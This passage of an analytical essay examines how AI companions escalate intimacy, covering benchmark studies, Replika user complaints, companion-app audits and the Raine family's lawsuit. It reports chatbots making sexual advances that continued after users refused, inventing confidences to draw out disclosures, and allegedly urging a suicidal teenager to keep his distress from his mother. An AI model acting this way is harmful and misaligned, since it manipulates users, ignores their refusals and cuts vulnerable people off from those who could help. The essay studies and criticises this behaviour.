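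This also affected the study's 24 main comparisons, each between one model's replies under one kind of pressure and its replies in the control condition. In ten, the conclusion depended on the grader, and in seven the graders disagreed about whether pressure raised or lowered the score. Singh and colleagues therefore rely on how the models rank and treat the sizes of the differences as specific to one grader.

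The simulated users push to escalate, which is the larger problem for telling who moved first. When a user says that the model is one of the most important relationships in their life and asks whether it feels the same, a warm answer may be unwise, but the user has asked for it. In one preliminary run of 36 turns, Grok 3 Fast called the user "my beloved", but the simulated user had instructions to keep escalating throughout. Singh and colleagues state that behaviour the AI initiates is outside the benchmark's scope, and they plan an extension in which the model gets an open turn.

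Only the 160 control conversations come near to testing initiative, and the most relevant signal in them is unsolicited emotional content. Across all five conditions, that signal averaged 0.49 under Claude's grading and 1.35 under GPT-5.2's, but the paper doesn't report its average for the control condition alone. The combined control score was 0.289 under Claude's grading, and this signal has a one-sixth weight in that score, so its control average could be anything from 0 to about 1.7. Anyone could calculate the exact figure from the transcripts and scores that Singh and colleagues have released.

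The answer would be useful but limited, since an average can hide a rare advance. A model that declares love once in 12 turns and keeps its boundaries in the other 11 averages 0.25 on this signal, which is lower than the average of 1 for a model that is neutral throughout. The control users also had instructions not to form a bond or express affection. They would be unlikely to follow an agent's lead, so the kind of drift that went from bad sleep to a love affair would have little chance to develop.

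### Tests of one turn and five turns

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models on 368 single messages based on what Reddit users had written about their AI companions. In one, the user says that the model is the only one who truly understands them. Another model classified each reply by whether it reinforced companionship, maintained a boundary or did neither. Reinforcing replies were more common for all four models.

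A single turn can't show drift, and because every message already seeks some closeness, the benchmark can't detect an unprompted advance. It could detect an agent that goes further than the user, since the user's level of intimacy is fixed and known. For example, if a user says they love talking to an agent, it might reply that it enjoys the talks too, or that it is in love with them. Both replies would probably count as reinforcing under Kaffee and colleagues' labels, but someone could grade the benchmark's replies again for intimacy and count how many exceed the user's level.

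In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) introduced AnthroBench, a test made up of five-turn conversations. They ran 960 of these with each of four models from 2024 and looked for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming emotions or referring to a relationship with the user. The simulated user was friendly and did not escalate, but the opening messages were designed to draw out human-like answers. A model that makes up a memory when a user asks what it enjoyed as a child has said something false, but it hasn't taken the initiative.

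For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. A one-turn test therefore misses a lot, but this isn't evidence of drift. If a behaviour appeared at random in 10% of replies, with no build-up, about 76% of the five-turn conversations containing it would show it for the first time after turn one, because four of the five turns come later.

Ibrahim and colleagues' other finding is more relevant. A reply was more likely to show human-like behaviour after another such reply than after a plain one. That could be the beginning of drift. It could also be that some conversations were about emotional subjects throughout, and the models behaved in a more human-like way in those. Five turns are too few to tell, and are only a tenth of the length of the fifty-turn example.

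*Beyond Small Talk* adapts both benchmarks to longer exchanges in which a simulated user confides in the model. Three language models grade each reply alongside the user's disclosure, which is nearly the right setup for telling who moved first. For AnthroBench's behaviours, however, they record only whether each one is present, so a reply that matches the user's level of intimacy can get the same label as one that goes beyond it.

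### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how often an agent exceeds the user's level when nobody pushes it to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* describes a conversation that quickly took on intimate undertones after a researcher asked a chatbot how old it was. This anecdote shows that it can happen, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many similar questions received a plain answer.

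A suitable experiment would use simulated users who stay at a fixed level, such as talking about everyday feelings, and who neither press for closeness nor resist it. A second group would follow whenever the agent moved to a higher level first, so that drift could develop. The conversations would run for at least fifty turns over several sessions. Graders would rate the user and the agent on the same scale, count the conversations in which the agent went above the user's level, and record by how much. The experiment would need to report results for general assistants and romantic personas separately.

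The experiment would have to be large. Even if none of Singh and colleagues' 160 control conversations contain an advance, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations with no advances. They would also need logs from ordinary users who had agreed to share them, since simulated users may not hint, joke or fall silent as people do.

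## Unrequested romance and sex

Nobody knows how often agents make unprompted romantic or sexual advances, but many users have described receiving them. Their accounts show that these advances take several forms, and that people who welcome one form often object to another.

### Four different moves

An agent can adopt an affectionate tone, for example by calling the user "dear". It can tell the user that it loves them. It can propose that they go from friends to partners, or from partners to spouses. It can also introduce sexual content, in words or pictures.

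The intimacy scale used earlier for auditing transcripts put declared love and sexual talk on the same level. That is enough to catch an agent that jumps to either one from small talk. It is too coarse for an established relationship, because a user who invites one, by saying "I love you" or by requesting an erotic story, hasn't asked for the other.

Making one of the four moves does not entitle the agent to make the next. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, describe an agent that argued otherwise. When a woman told her companion that she disliked how it turned every topic towards sex, it replied that their relationship had already reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature.

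Consent to a closer relationship usually covers milder behaviour, so a user who sets up a romantic partner has presumably agreed to be called "dear". But consent to mild behaviour doesn't cover stronger behaviour. A user who enjoys endearments may be more likely than average to welcome a declaration of love, which raises the probability in Horvitz's formula, but even a high probability is only a guess about what the user wants.

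Relationship status is the hardest of the four to interpret because people disagree about what it includes. Some users who choose a "romantic partner" expect sex and others don't. A developer can avoid guessing by making sexual content a separate setting.

### Eight hundred complaints about Replika

The largest collection of complaints about unwanted advances concerns Replika, a chatbot that Luka released in 2017. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi gathered 154,315 English Google Play reviews of it, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. A GPT-3.5 model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. The researchers read the flagged reviews, rejected 240 as false alarms, and sorted the other 800 by what the reviewer described.

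| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's own photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances tied to a paid subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Advances despite settings, downvotes or commands meant to stop them | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the relationship | 79 | 9.9% |
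| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Some reviews fall into more than one category. Excluding the 317 that gave too little detail, 37% included complaints about advances that continued after an objection.

The study has no separate category for unsolicited advances, because all 800 reviews are complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour. But an unwanted advance isn't always unrequested. A user might flirt first and then object when the agent goes further than they like, and it's rarely clear from a short review who began.

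In the clearest cases, the user had no time to start anything or had asked for the opposite. One agent told a reviewer it had "missed" them and offered blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message. Another reviewer had chosen the "brother" setting so that the agent wouldn't flirt, but it flirted anyway. Even some users who had asked for romance received advances they didn't want. One paid $5 for the "romantic partner" setting and then complained of being assaulted in roleplay.

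In the complaints about payment, the agent typically began a sexual conversation or sent a blurred picture, and the app then offered a subscription to continue the conversation or see the picture. Someone had to decide to blur the picture and charge for it, whereas a language model could start flirting without anyone at the company intending it, because its training text was full of romance.

These figures don't show how common unwanted advances are among all Replika users. The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews that the researchers searched, but most people never review an app, and those who do are often unusually pleased or angry. The researchers also probably missed some complaints, because they reread all the reviews the model flagged but not the roughly 34,000 it did not flag. They also excluded long reviews, which may have been the most detailed.

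The timing of the complaints is more informative. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. At first, only female avatars could send erotic ones. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when male avatars began sending them too, and fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features early in 2023. Users' tastes are unlikely to have changed that quickly, so product changes probably caused much of the rise and fall. News coverage may have influenced who wrote reviews, but the peak came just before the press began covering the story.

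### What sixteen users experienced

Reviews are too short to show how an advance developed. Chen and Hiniker interviewed sixteen people, apparently the same sixteen as in their earlier paper on AI romance, and thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The participants chose the excerpts, so these show what advances can look like but not how common they are.

One woman, who used the general assistants Claude and Gemini, began a romance with one of them after it wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing. The agent ended the essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had just written, it replied, "Well, would you be willing?", and she said yes.

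The word "partner" could have meant a collaborator, as is ordinary in an acknowledgement, and the agent could have given that explanation when she asked. Instead, it asked a question that turned the ambiguous phrase into a proposal. Unless their earlier chats were already romantic, this was an unrequested escalation. She welcomed it and was still in the relationship more than a year later, but someone who had wanted only an essay might have found the same question alarming.

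Another woman had a worse experience with a character that a user had created on Character.AI. During a dinner scene, the agent began making sexual remarks. She told it to stop, and it apologised but then started again. The character had seemed like a gentleman at first. She had chosen him as a partner without knowing the book he came from, in which he had a mental illness.

In a milder case, a man roleplaying with ChatGPT set up a scene in which he and his companion, who were not yet in a romantic relationship, slept in separate rooms. The agent wrote that the companion ran to his room and got into his bed while he slept. He could have deleted the message or rewritten the scene, but the agent had still overridden the separate rooms, his clearest statement about the relationship.

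Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for such features, which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The term extends the older idea of a dark pattern, such as a website that makes it easy to subscribe and hard to cancel.

It fits Replika's blurred pictures well, because the user responds to what looks like affection and the company gets a subscription. It fits the essay less well, because nothing in the interview shows that the agent's developer wanted the romance or gained from it, and the woman may have acted in her own interest when she said yes. Chen and Hiniker write that companions are "designed" to hold on to their users, but interviews and excerpts can't show what a designer intended. The sexual remarks at dinner could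 have come from the company's training, from the user who wrote the character, or from romance fiction in the training data.

The concept is still useful if it describes effects instead of motives. An auditor could ask whether an advance led the user to pay, stay longer or reveal more, and whether the user would have chosen that beforehand. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions adjust their intimacy to the user's instead of always trying to increase it. An agent that followed this advice would still have thanked its human collaborator but wouldn't have proposed.

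### Sexual content on the first screen

An app can also escalate a relationship outside the chat, through its menus, pictures and rewards. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues went through five popular companion apps as a new user would, for *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). They followed a script for setting up an account, using the app for free and then subscribing, and noted each manipulative or sexualised feature they saw.

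Two of the apps, HiWaifu and Linky, showed sexualised content on the first screen, whether or not the user had asked for it. The researchers recorded 32 instances of objectification or erotica: 24 in Linky, four in Paradot, two each in HiWaifu and Nomi, and none in Replika. Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens.

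These are counts of what researchers noticed on short visits, so they don't measure how often each app's agent makes advances. The researchers registered as a man who wanted to talk to women, and people who register differently might see different things. A first screen full of sexualised pictures at least shows people what the app is like, so anyone who dislikes it can leave before forming an attachment. But a person who came for friendship sees the pictures before they can refuse them.

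Linky, Paradot and Replika also use relationship levels. Users progress by taking certain actions, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Withholding romance until a high level would prevent lingerie pictures at the seventh message. But the levels reward activity, so a user who talks every day about a difficult boss may reach the intimate level without wanting intimacy. A better system would let users turn romance on once they reached a certain level, and would leave it off until they chose to.

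### How people judge these moves

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, pairs of replies in eleven scenarios. Only one reply in each pair contained a manipulative move. The participants said whether anything seemed manipulative and which reply they preferred.

In the sexual scenario, 31 of the 34 recognised the manipulation. We can infer little from this about romance between adults and agents, because the user in the scenario was 14 and the agent was playing a Disney princess. People who object to that might be happy with an adult companion that flirts.

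In another scenario, closer to an ordinary first move, the user has had an uneventful day and is giving short answers when the agent asks whether it can ask something personal. Several participants found this intrusive. One said it crossed a line but did not consider it manipulative, and one thought it could be a fun twist. The paper attributes both reactions to the same person. That may be a mistake, but one person could feel both ways, since the favourable comment was about talking to a chatbot for fun.

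Across all eleven scenarios, participants recognised manipulation in 310 cases and still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of them (18.4%). Most of these scenarios had nothing to do with intimacy, and one was about product recommendations. Participants were also comparing replies on a slide, which is easier than responding to an agent they have talked to for months. But the result counts against a rule that bans every move most people would call manipulative, because some people knowingly choose such moves.

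### The case for letting the agent go first

People who want bolder companions can point to what users choose. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* analysed the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular chatbots on Character.AI, where users create and share characters. About 63% of the descriptions set up an intimate relationship with the user, compared with 51% in a random sample of 1,000. Julia Kieserman, the study's lead author, says in NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* that creators were exploring fantasies with a technology that can give "unexpected feedback".

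A defender of unrequested romantic or sexual advances could argue that people choose companions partly for surprise, and an agent that waits for permission can't surprise them. They could add that a partner who never starts anything is a poor partner, because the other person has to plan every date and begin every conversation.

The first argument depends on what kind of surprise people want. One Character.AI user enjoyed writing stories with chatbots because the bots' replies were unpredictable. That is a reason to let an agent invent a rival or a shipwreck in a story the user has chosen, but it doesn't show that the user wants the story to turn unexpectedly into a romance. Another user did want a bot to fall in love with them, but more slowly, and complained that it proposed after a single compliment.

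If anything, the 63% figure supports asking for permission. Someone who picks a character described as their boyfriend has given standing permission for romance. The popularity of these characters shows that many people willingly give that permission, but not that people who choose other characters, or open a general assistant, would welcome the same behaviour.

The figure also covers only what creators wrote, because the researchers didn't analyse any chats. Creators only have to supply a name and a greeting, so some users may first learn that a character is romantic from its greeting. Kieserman thinks these chatbots are generally closer to fan fiction than to a replacement for companionship. That makes them weaker evidence about what people want from a companion that addresses them as themselves.

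On the second argument, some users do complain about passive partners. One wrote on Reddit that a favourite character used to be adventurous but now forgot things and "never takes any initiative". A romantic companion that always waited for this user to flirt would disappoint them. But the user had already chosen the character and the kind of relationship. The agent can suggest an evening by the sea or start flirting without escalating, because both are within the relationship the user asked for. This argument doesn't justify an agent in starting a romance with someone who hasn't asked for one.

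Complaints about too little sexual content were also far more common in the Reddit posts than complaints about too much. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Replika reviews, because people who post in a forum about Character.AI are mostly people who kept using it, while many of those who complained about Replika were explaining why they had stopped. Neither group represents users in general. Most of the Reddit complaints were also about filters that blocked scenes users were trying to have. Removing such filters for adults would let the agent respond to requests without requiring it to make more advances of its own.

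A defender can also reasonably argue that a mistaken advance does little harm if the product responds properly to a refusal. That argument was weak for Replika during the period of the reviews, when users reported that "no", "stop" and the downvote button all failed.

### Consent, unequal power and age

Namvarpour and colleagues apply affirmative consent, a standard from feminist writing on sexual harassment. It requires consent to be voluntary, informed, specific, and easy to give and take back. The staircase argument fails because consent must be specific, and agreeing to a relationship isn't agreeing to sex. Because consent must also be informed, the woman who chose a character from a book she didn't know hadn't really accepted his behaviour.

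One objection is that people don't ask for consent before flirting. They flirt to find out whether the other person is interested, and a rule requiring permission for every hint would end most courtship. Nobody wrongs a friend merely by asking them out, so it is unclear why an agent should meet a higher standard.

Whether an agent should initiate romance or sex depends on whether the user can refuse before it happens. Asking to become someone's partner is already an escalation, but the user can say no, and the agent does not become their partner. Users can't refuse an unprompted sexual message in the same way, because they have already read it by the time they can object. The argument from consent is therefore strongest against unprompted sexual messages and pictures. It is weaker against a proposal of partnership and has little force against a friendly endearment.

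Namvarpour and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including a safeword that always works, limits that the user sets at the start, and regular questions about whether the user is comfortable. The first two are sensible. Regular questions are riskier because they can raise the subject of sex, so they should be limited to users who have already turned on sexual content.

Namvarpour and colleagues also compare Replika's behaviour to workplace harassment, in which an employee puts up with advances to keep a job. Some users relied on the app for emotional support and may have tolerated advances to keep that support. One reviewer installed the app to talk about their anxiety and was crying when they wrote the review.

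The comparison goes too far for a casual user. An agent can't dismiss anyone or damage their career, and a casual user can delete the app without losing anything they care about. The comparison is more convincing for someone who has confided in the same agent for a year and has nobody else to talk to. The company can also change the agent's behaviour or its price at any time, and the user can do little about it except leave.

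About 26% of the popular Character.AI descriptions involved a power imbalance within the story, usually with the character above the user, such as a boss or a celebrity. A user who chooses to play a mafia boss's assistant hasn't given the agent any authority over them outside the game. The agent should be free to be domineering in the story, but it should still stop at once when the user asks.

Children are the simplest case. A child can't consent to sexual content from an adult product even by asking for it, so the usual test of who initiated it doesn't apply. Of the 800 Replika reviews, 21 came from people who identified themselves as minors. One of them described sexual roleplay that continued after they told the agent their age.

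An agent often doesn't know how old a user is, which is a strong reason not to introduce sexual content unprompted. If one in twenty of an app's new users were under 18, an agent that made sexual advances to a thousand of them would reach about fifty children. An adult setting that is off by default gives the company a point at which to check age before any such message. (Some laws now set separate requirements for minors.)

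### The dispute over Replika's business

Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, and a dispute followed over whether the company had used sexual content to sell subscriptions. Tong's Reuters article the following month, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, reported both sides. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model, and that the company put more emphasis on such content once it realised this could increase subscriptions.

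Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, denied that it had lured users with promises of sex, saying it had never promised adult content and that users had found ways to have conversations it wasn't built for. She acknowledged that the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures alongside a short experiment in which agents sent "hot selfies". She didn't consider these sexual because the avatars weren't fully naked, and said that most of the company's advertising presented Replika as a helpful friend.

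Both had reasons to shade their accounts. Rodichev had left to run another chatbot company, while Kuyda was dealing with angry customers and an Italian ban that cited risks to minors. But even on Kuyda's account, the company had advertised suggestive pictures. It also charged $69.99 a year for a subscription that let users make their Replika a romantic partner, and 250,000 of its 2 million users were paying subscribers. It clearly sold romance, therefore, and the reviews that describe blurred pictures and payment screens support Rodichev's claim that it used sexual content to sell subscriptions as well. They don't show how much of its income came from this, or whether anyone deliberately trained the agent to make advances. (Replika's training on users' votes offers another possible explanation for the advances.)

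Kuyda said the new limit would be "PG-13 romance", and that neither the Italian ban nor investors had prompted the change. The change stopped much of what reviewers had complained about, but it also took away something other users had chosen. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had "married" his Replika in the app after a relationship that began as friendship. After the change, the agent started rejecting him, and he told Tong he was grieving. The company could have stopped unrequested advances and still allowed roleplay for adults who had asked for it.

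Later evidence about Replika is mixed. Namvarpour and colleagues found that Replika ran advertisements in the summer of 2024 promoting flirting, roleplay and provocative selfies. By November 2025, Rauh and colleagues recorded no erotica during their visits to the app, although it still had relationship levels. The app also displayed the user's companion behind the subscription screen, where the companion responded warmly when the user bought something for it.

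## Secrecy and exclusive confidence

A user tells an agent that they want to quit their job and haven't yet told their husband. The agent could keep this to itself, for instance by not mentioning it when the husband borrows the tablet. It could ask what has made the job so bad. It could suggest that the user not tell him about the conversation. Or it could claim to understand how the user feels and say that their husband never would.

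Keeping the plan private limits what the agent does. Asking about the job invites the user to confide more. Suggesting that the user keep quiet is a request for concealment, which limits what the user tells others. The last reply is a claim of exclusivity, which gives the user a reason to hide things even though the agent hasn't asked them to. An agent can do any of these without the others, just as a doctor can keep a patient's illness private without asking the patient to hide the appointment.

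### Which of the four an agent may start

An agent needs no permission to be discreet, because discretion doesn't change the relationship in a way the user has to accept or refuse. Discretion was part of the appeal for the man in Chen and Hiniker's study whose girlfriend had passed on his secret. But the agent shouldn't promise more privacy than the company provides. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. They may be wrong about OpenAI, but an agent usually can't know who reads its logs, so it shouldn't write "I'll never tell a soul".

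An agent may invite a user to confide in it if the invitation stays close to what the user has already raised. If a user has complained about work, the agent could ask, "What's made the job so bad?" "Tell me something you've never told your husband" goes well beyond what the user has raised, and it asks for something specifically because the husband doesn't know it.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as a companion who remembered past talks with one that presented itself as a stranger every time. Each participant had two sessions with one of the chatbots over two days, one about emotions and one about facts. When the emotional session came first, people felt more comfortable confiding in the stranger. When the factual session came first, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the companion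 more. Some found the companion intrusive unless low-risk factual talk had built some rapport. An agent that acts familiar from the first conversation may therefore be poorly placed to ask for a secret.

An agent shouldn't claim to be the only one who understands a user, because it can't know that. It has never met the user's husband, for example, and knows him only from what the user has typed, perhaps mostly on bad days. This is true even if the user makes the claim first, as in the test message that Kaffee and colleagues based on Reddit posts. Matching a user's affection can be harmless, but agreeing that nobody else understands them is an unfounded claim about other people. The agent can say it is glad that talking helps and ask whether anyone else knows part of the story.

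It shouldn't ask for concealment either, apart from a few cases of real danger.

### How one disclosure draws out another

Social penetration theory describes a step-by-step exchange of confidences. Each one shows that a subject is open for discussion and obliges the listener to share something similarly personal. An agent can start this exchange at any time by confiding something first.

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, reported two experiments on whether computers can draw people out in this way. The first found that reciprocity (the computer gives some information before asking for any) and sequence (the order of topics) affect whether people reveal intimate things to a computer. The second provided evidence that such an exchange affects how people behave as consumers in later interactions. Moon was writing about marketing, and a marketer would want both the information and the change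 in behavior.

In an experiment by Park, Lee and Yoon at Yonsei University in South Korea, people disclosed more deeply when their on-screen agent disclosed more intimate things, and said more when it disclosed a larger amount. But the more intimate the agent's disclosures were, the less people liked and trusted it. They also expected to become closer in the long run to an agent that kept to general matters at a first meeting than to one that was extremely personal. A user's confession is therefore poor evidence that they welcomed the agent's, and a company that measured only how much users revealed would favor the agent they trusted less.

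Language models can keep up the exchange for much longer. *MATE* (2025) describes two studies in which GPT-4o and each participant worked through 33 prompts, ordered from shallow to deep. The prompts came from a well-known set of 36 that psychologists wrote for pairs of people, and the researchers dropped three that required the partners to see each other. They divided the rest into three stages of 11, each lasting about 15 minutes, and spent two minutes after each stage measuring how the relationship was developing. At each stage, the model disclosed things at the same depth as the prompts. In the second study, it also criticised its own reply before the participant saw it.

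This procedure combines Moon's two factors and moves from small talk to deep disclosure in about 45 minutes. It is still safer than what most users have, because the researchers' list determined how personal each question would be, and the participants had come to take part in a study. A companion app on someone's phone generates its own questions, and they have no set end.

More disclosure from a machine doesn't always help. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), researchers varied how much a robot disclosed during a shared task, and the results went in the opposite direction from what earlier work had led them to expect. The more forthcoming robot talked about its supposed past conversations with other people. Its prompts got participants to disclose in the moment, but participants doubted that the exchange was authentic, and one compared it to "trying to trick me into talking". The researchers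 think participants may not have counted the robot's stories as self-disclosure, in which case the study provides little evidence about confidences that people believe.

### Whether it matters that the confidence is invented

An agent has no manager or childhood, so it has to make something up if it responds to a user's disclosures about such subjects with equally personal ones. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that an agent's disclosures can increase users' own disclosures, their satisfaction and their intention to come back, provided they seem relevant and appropriate. The researchers therefore invented personas to fit whatever was worrying the user, and compared them with generic disclosure and with no persona.

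An invented confidence is worse than a real one, even if both draw out the same reply. Suppose a conversational agent tells a student who has failed an exam that it failed its first year too, and recovered. From a real person, the student would learn that someone in the same position had recovered, and would owe that person a little candour for admitting the failure. From the agent, the student learns nothing about anyone's recovery. The agent also risked nothing by telling the story, so the student owes it no candour, but may still confide something true in return.

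Users' knowledge that an agent is a program is a good defence of invented confidences inside a story or a persona that the user chose. People cry at novels without accusing the novelist of fraud. The defence is weaker elsewhere, because this knowledge doesn't reliably prevent people from feeling that they owe the agent something. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companions that seemed to come from or concern teenagers, and found that awareness that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress.

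Confiding in users to get them to confide back wouldn't be acceptable just because what the agent says is true. A salesman who describes his real divorce to get a customer talking about theirs is still manipulating the customer. By contrast, an agent can usefully tell a user that it may lose track of what they told it last week, because the user can act on that information and the agent asks for nothing in return.

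### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. The following account of his chats consists of allegations from their *Complaint* (2025) and *First Amended Complaint*, and their lawyers chose which passages to include.

According to the Raines, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about his feelings by late autumn. When he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. This claim of exclusivity went beyond what Adam had said, since he had named two confidants.

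In March 2025 Adam told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew he had tried to end his life. It allegedly thanked him for trusting it and described being the only one to carry that truth as both human and heartbreaking. Adam spoke of the exclusive bond first, so the reply would probably pass a test based on who escalated. This is a serious limitation of the test, because when a user's secret is that their life is in danger, warmly accepting the role of sole confidant is wrong, whoever raised it first.

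The allegations about his family are the most serious. On March 27, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT allegedly told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her, for now, about this kind of pain. A few minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to and said, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It then offered to help him think about whom he might safely talk to, if he ever wanted to, or to "keep it just here, just us".

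Asking someone to put a dangerous object away can be sensible advice, and the last message did mention talking to someone else. But Adam had just proposed a way of being found, and the alleged reply offered him the chat instead. If the quotations are fair, this was plainly an unrequested proposal of concealment, because he had asked for the opposite.

In a court filing that November, OpenAI's lawyers called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that it had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI also argued that he broke the terms of use and disguised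 his intentions to get around the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. By OpenAI's account, he also said that he had reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him.

Much of this concerns what caused his death, not whether the chatbot proposed secrecy. Both sides could be right about the secrecy, because a chatbot can refer a user to trusted people a hundred times over seven months and still advise him against telling his mother on the one evening he was considering it. The full logs would include what the chatbot said just before and after that exchange.

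The case is still pending. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over Matthew Raine's opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that design choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are product defects.

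Eight American states also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite some models' sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated people and made them dependent. The charges that Bernard and Hendrix describe do not include secrecy or isolation from family. The private suits come closer to such charges. In the petition that led to the February order, lawyers alleged that ChatGPT's constant availability could supplant human relationships.

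### The argument against proposing secrecy

The people around a user can notice things an agent can't. A brother may see that someone has stopped eating, and a friend may say that a plan to lend a stranger money sounds like a scam. They can also come round or ring a doctor. If the agent has misjudged the user, these people are the most likely to correct it, but only if they know what is going on. So when an agent proposes secrecy, it makes all its other mistakes harder to catch.

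The agent also gains nothing legitimate from secrecy. A person who asks a lover to be discreet may understandably want to protect a job or a marriage, but an agent has neither. People who don't know about the user's subscription can't talk them out of it, so the agent's company may gain from the secrecy, which is a reason to distrust the request.

Horvitz's threshold for acting, C / (B + C), also implies that an agent should never propose keeping the relationship secret. If the proposal gives the user no benefit beyond what they could get by choosing secrecy themselves, the benefit B is 0 and the threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed. Secrecy also makes estimates of the harm, C, unreliable, because the people who might have reported the harm never hear about it.

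One argument for secrecy is that people can always tell a secret later but can't take it back once they have told it. This is a good reason for an agent not to push people into telling. It doesn't apply when waiting is dangerous, as it was for Adam Raine, and it never justifies keeping the agent secret.

"Never propose secrecy" is still too strong if taken literally. An agent should tell people to keep their passwords to themselves, and it may need to advise a user who asks how to look for a new job not to tell their boss yet. These suggestions serve an aim the user already has and leave the user free to tell a spouse or a friend. An agent should therefore never propose hiding the relationship or the conversation for the agent's sake, or hiding anything from everyone. It should suggest keeping one matter from one person only when the user's own situation provides a reason.

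### When the user has good reason to hide something

Someone planning to leave an abusive partner may have hidden the plan for months before mentioning it to an agent. Helping them keep it hidden serves a need they already have. The agent can warn them that the partner may be able to read the chat, suggest a safer device and help them find a specialist service.

The case is harder if the user writes that they are going to tell the partner tonight. An agent that knows the partner has been violent should say that telling him could be dangerous, and suggest speaking to a specialist or a trusted friend first. In doing so, it proposes concealment without being asked. Such proposals are banned because they remove the people who could notice harm, but here the partner is the likely source of the harm, and the agent's suggestion brings in someone else.

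The agent has heard only one side and could be wrong about the partner, so it should rely on specific dangers the user has described, such as threats or earlier violence, not on a general sense that somebody is unsupportive. One conversation that a mother handled badly doesn't meet that standard. Nothing in the exchange the Raines quote suggests that Adam's mother was a danger to him.

A gay teenager whose parents have said they would throw out a gay child also has good reason to keep quiet at home. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, users valued companions for comfort, recognition and a chance to explore their identity, although some posts also described companions replacing people. Software selected the posts likely to be relevant to teenagers, so some of the writers may have been adults. An agent can give this teenager a place to talk without urging them to come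 out. If the app lets parents see any part of the chats, it should make that clear before the teenager confides anything.

If a teenager tells an agent something they are hiding from hostile parents, the agent shouldn't become the only one who knows. It can ask whether there is an aunt, a teacher or a helpline the teenager would trust, and drop the subject if they say no. It also shouldn't say "this stays between us", even though the teenager may want to hear it, because the parents' hostility is a reason to keep the secret only from them.

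If the same teenager becomes suicidal, the agent can explain that someone needs to know about the risk but doesn't have to know that the teenager is gay. The agent should also say that a school counsellor may have to tell the parents about the risk, so that the teenager can decide beforehand how much to explain.

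## Proposals to meet in person

Suppose a user mentions that their weekend looks empty. The agent could invite them to its flat on Saturday, suggest a walk by the river, or ask whether their sister, who has just moved back to town, might be free for lunch.

An agent that invites a user to its flat falsely implies that it has a body and a flat. Whether an agent should send someone out for a walk or an errand depends on the purpose of the trip and what could go wrong. Suggesting that a user have lunch with their sister may be the most useful proposal an agent can make, because it leads to company that the agent can't provide.

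### The invitation from "Big sis Billie"

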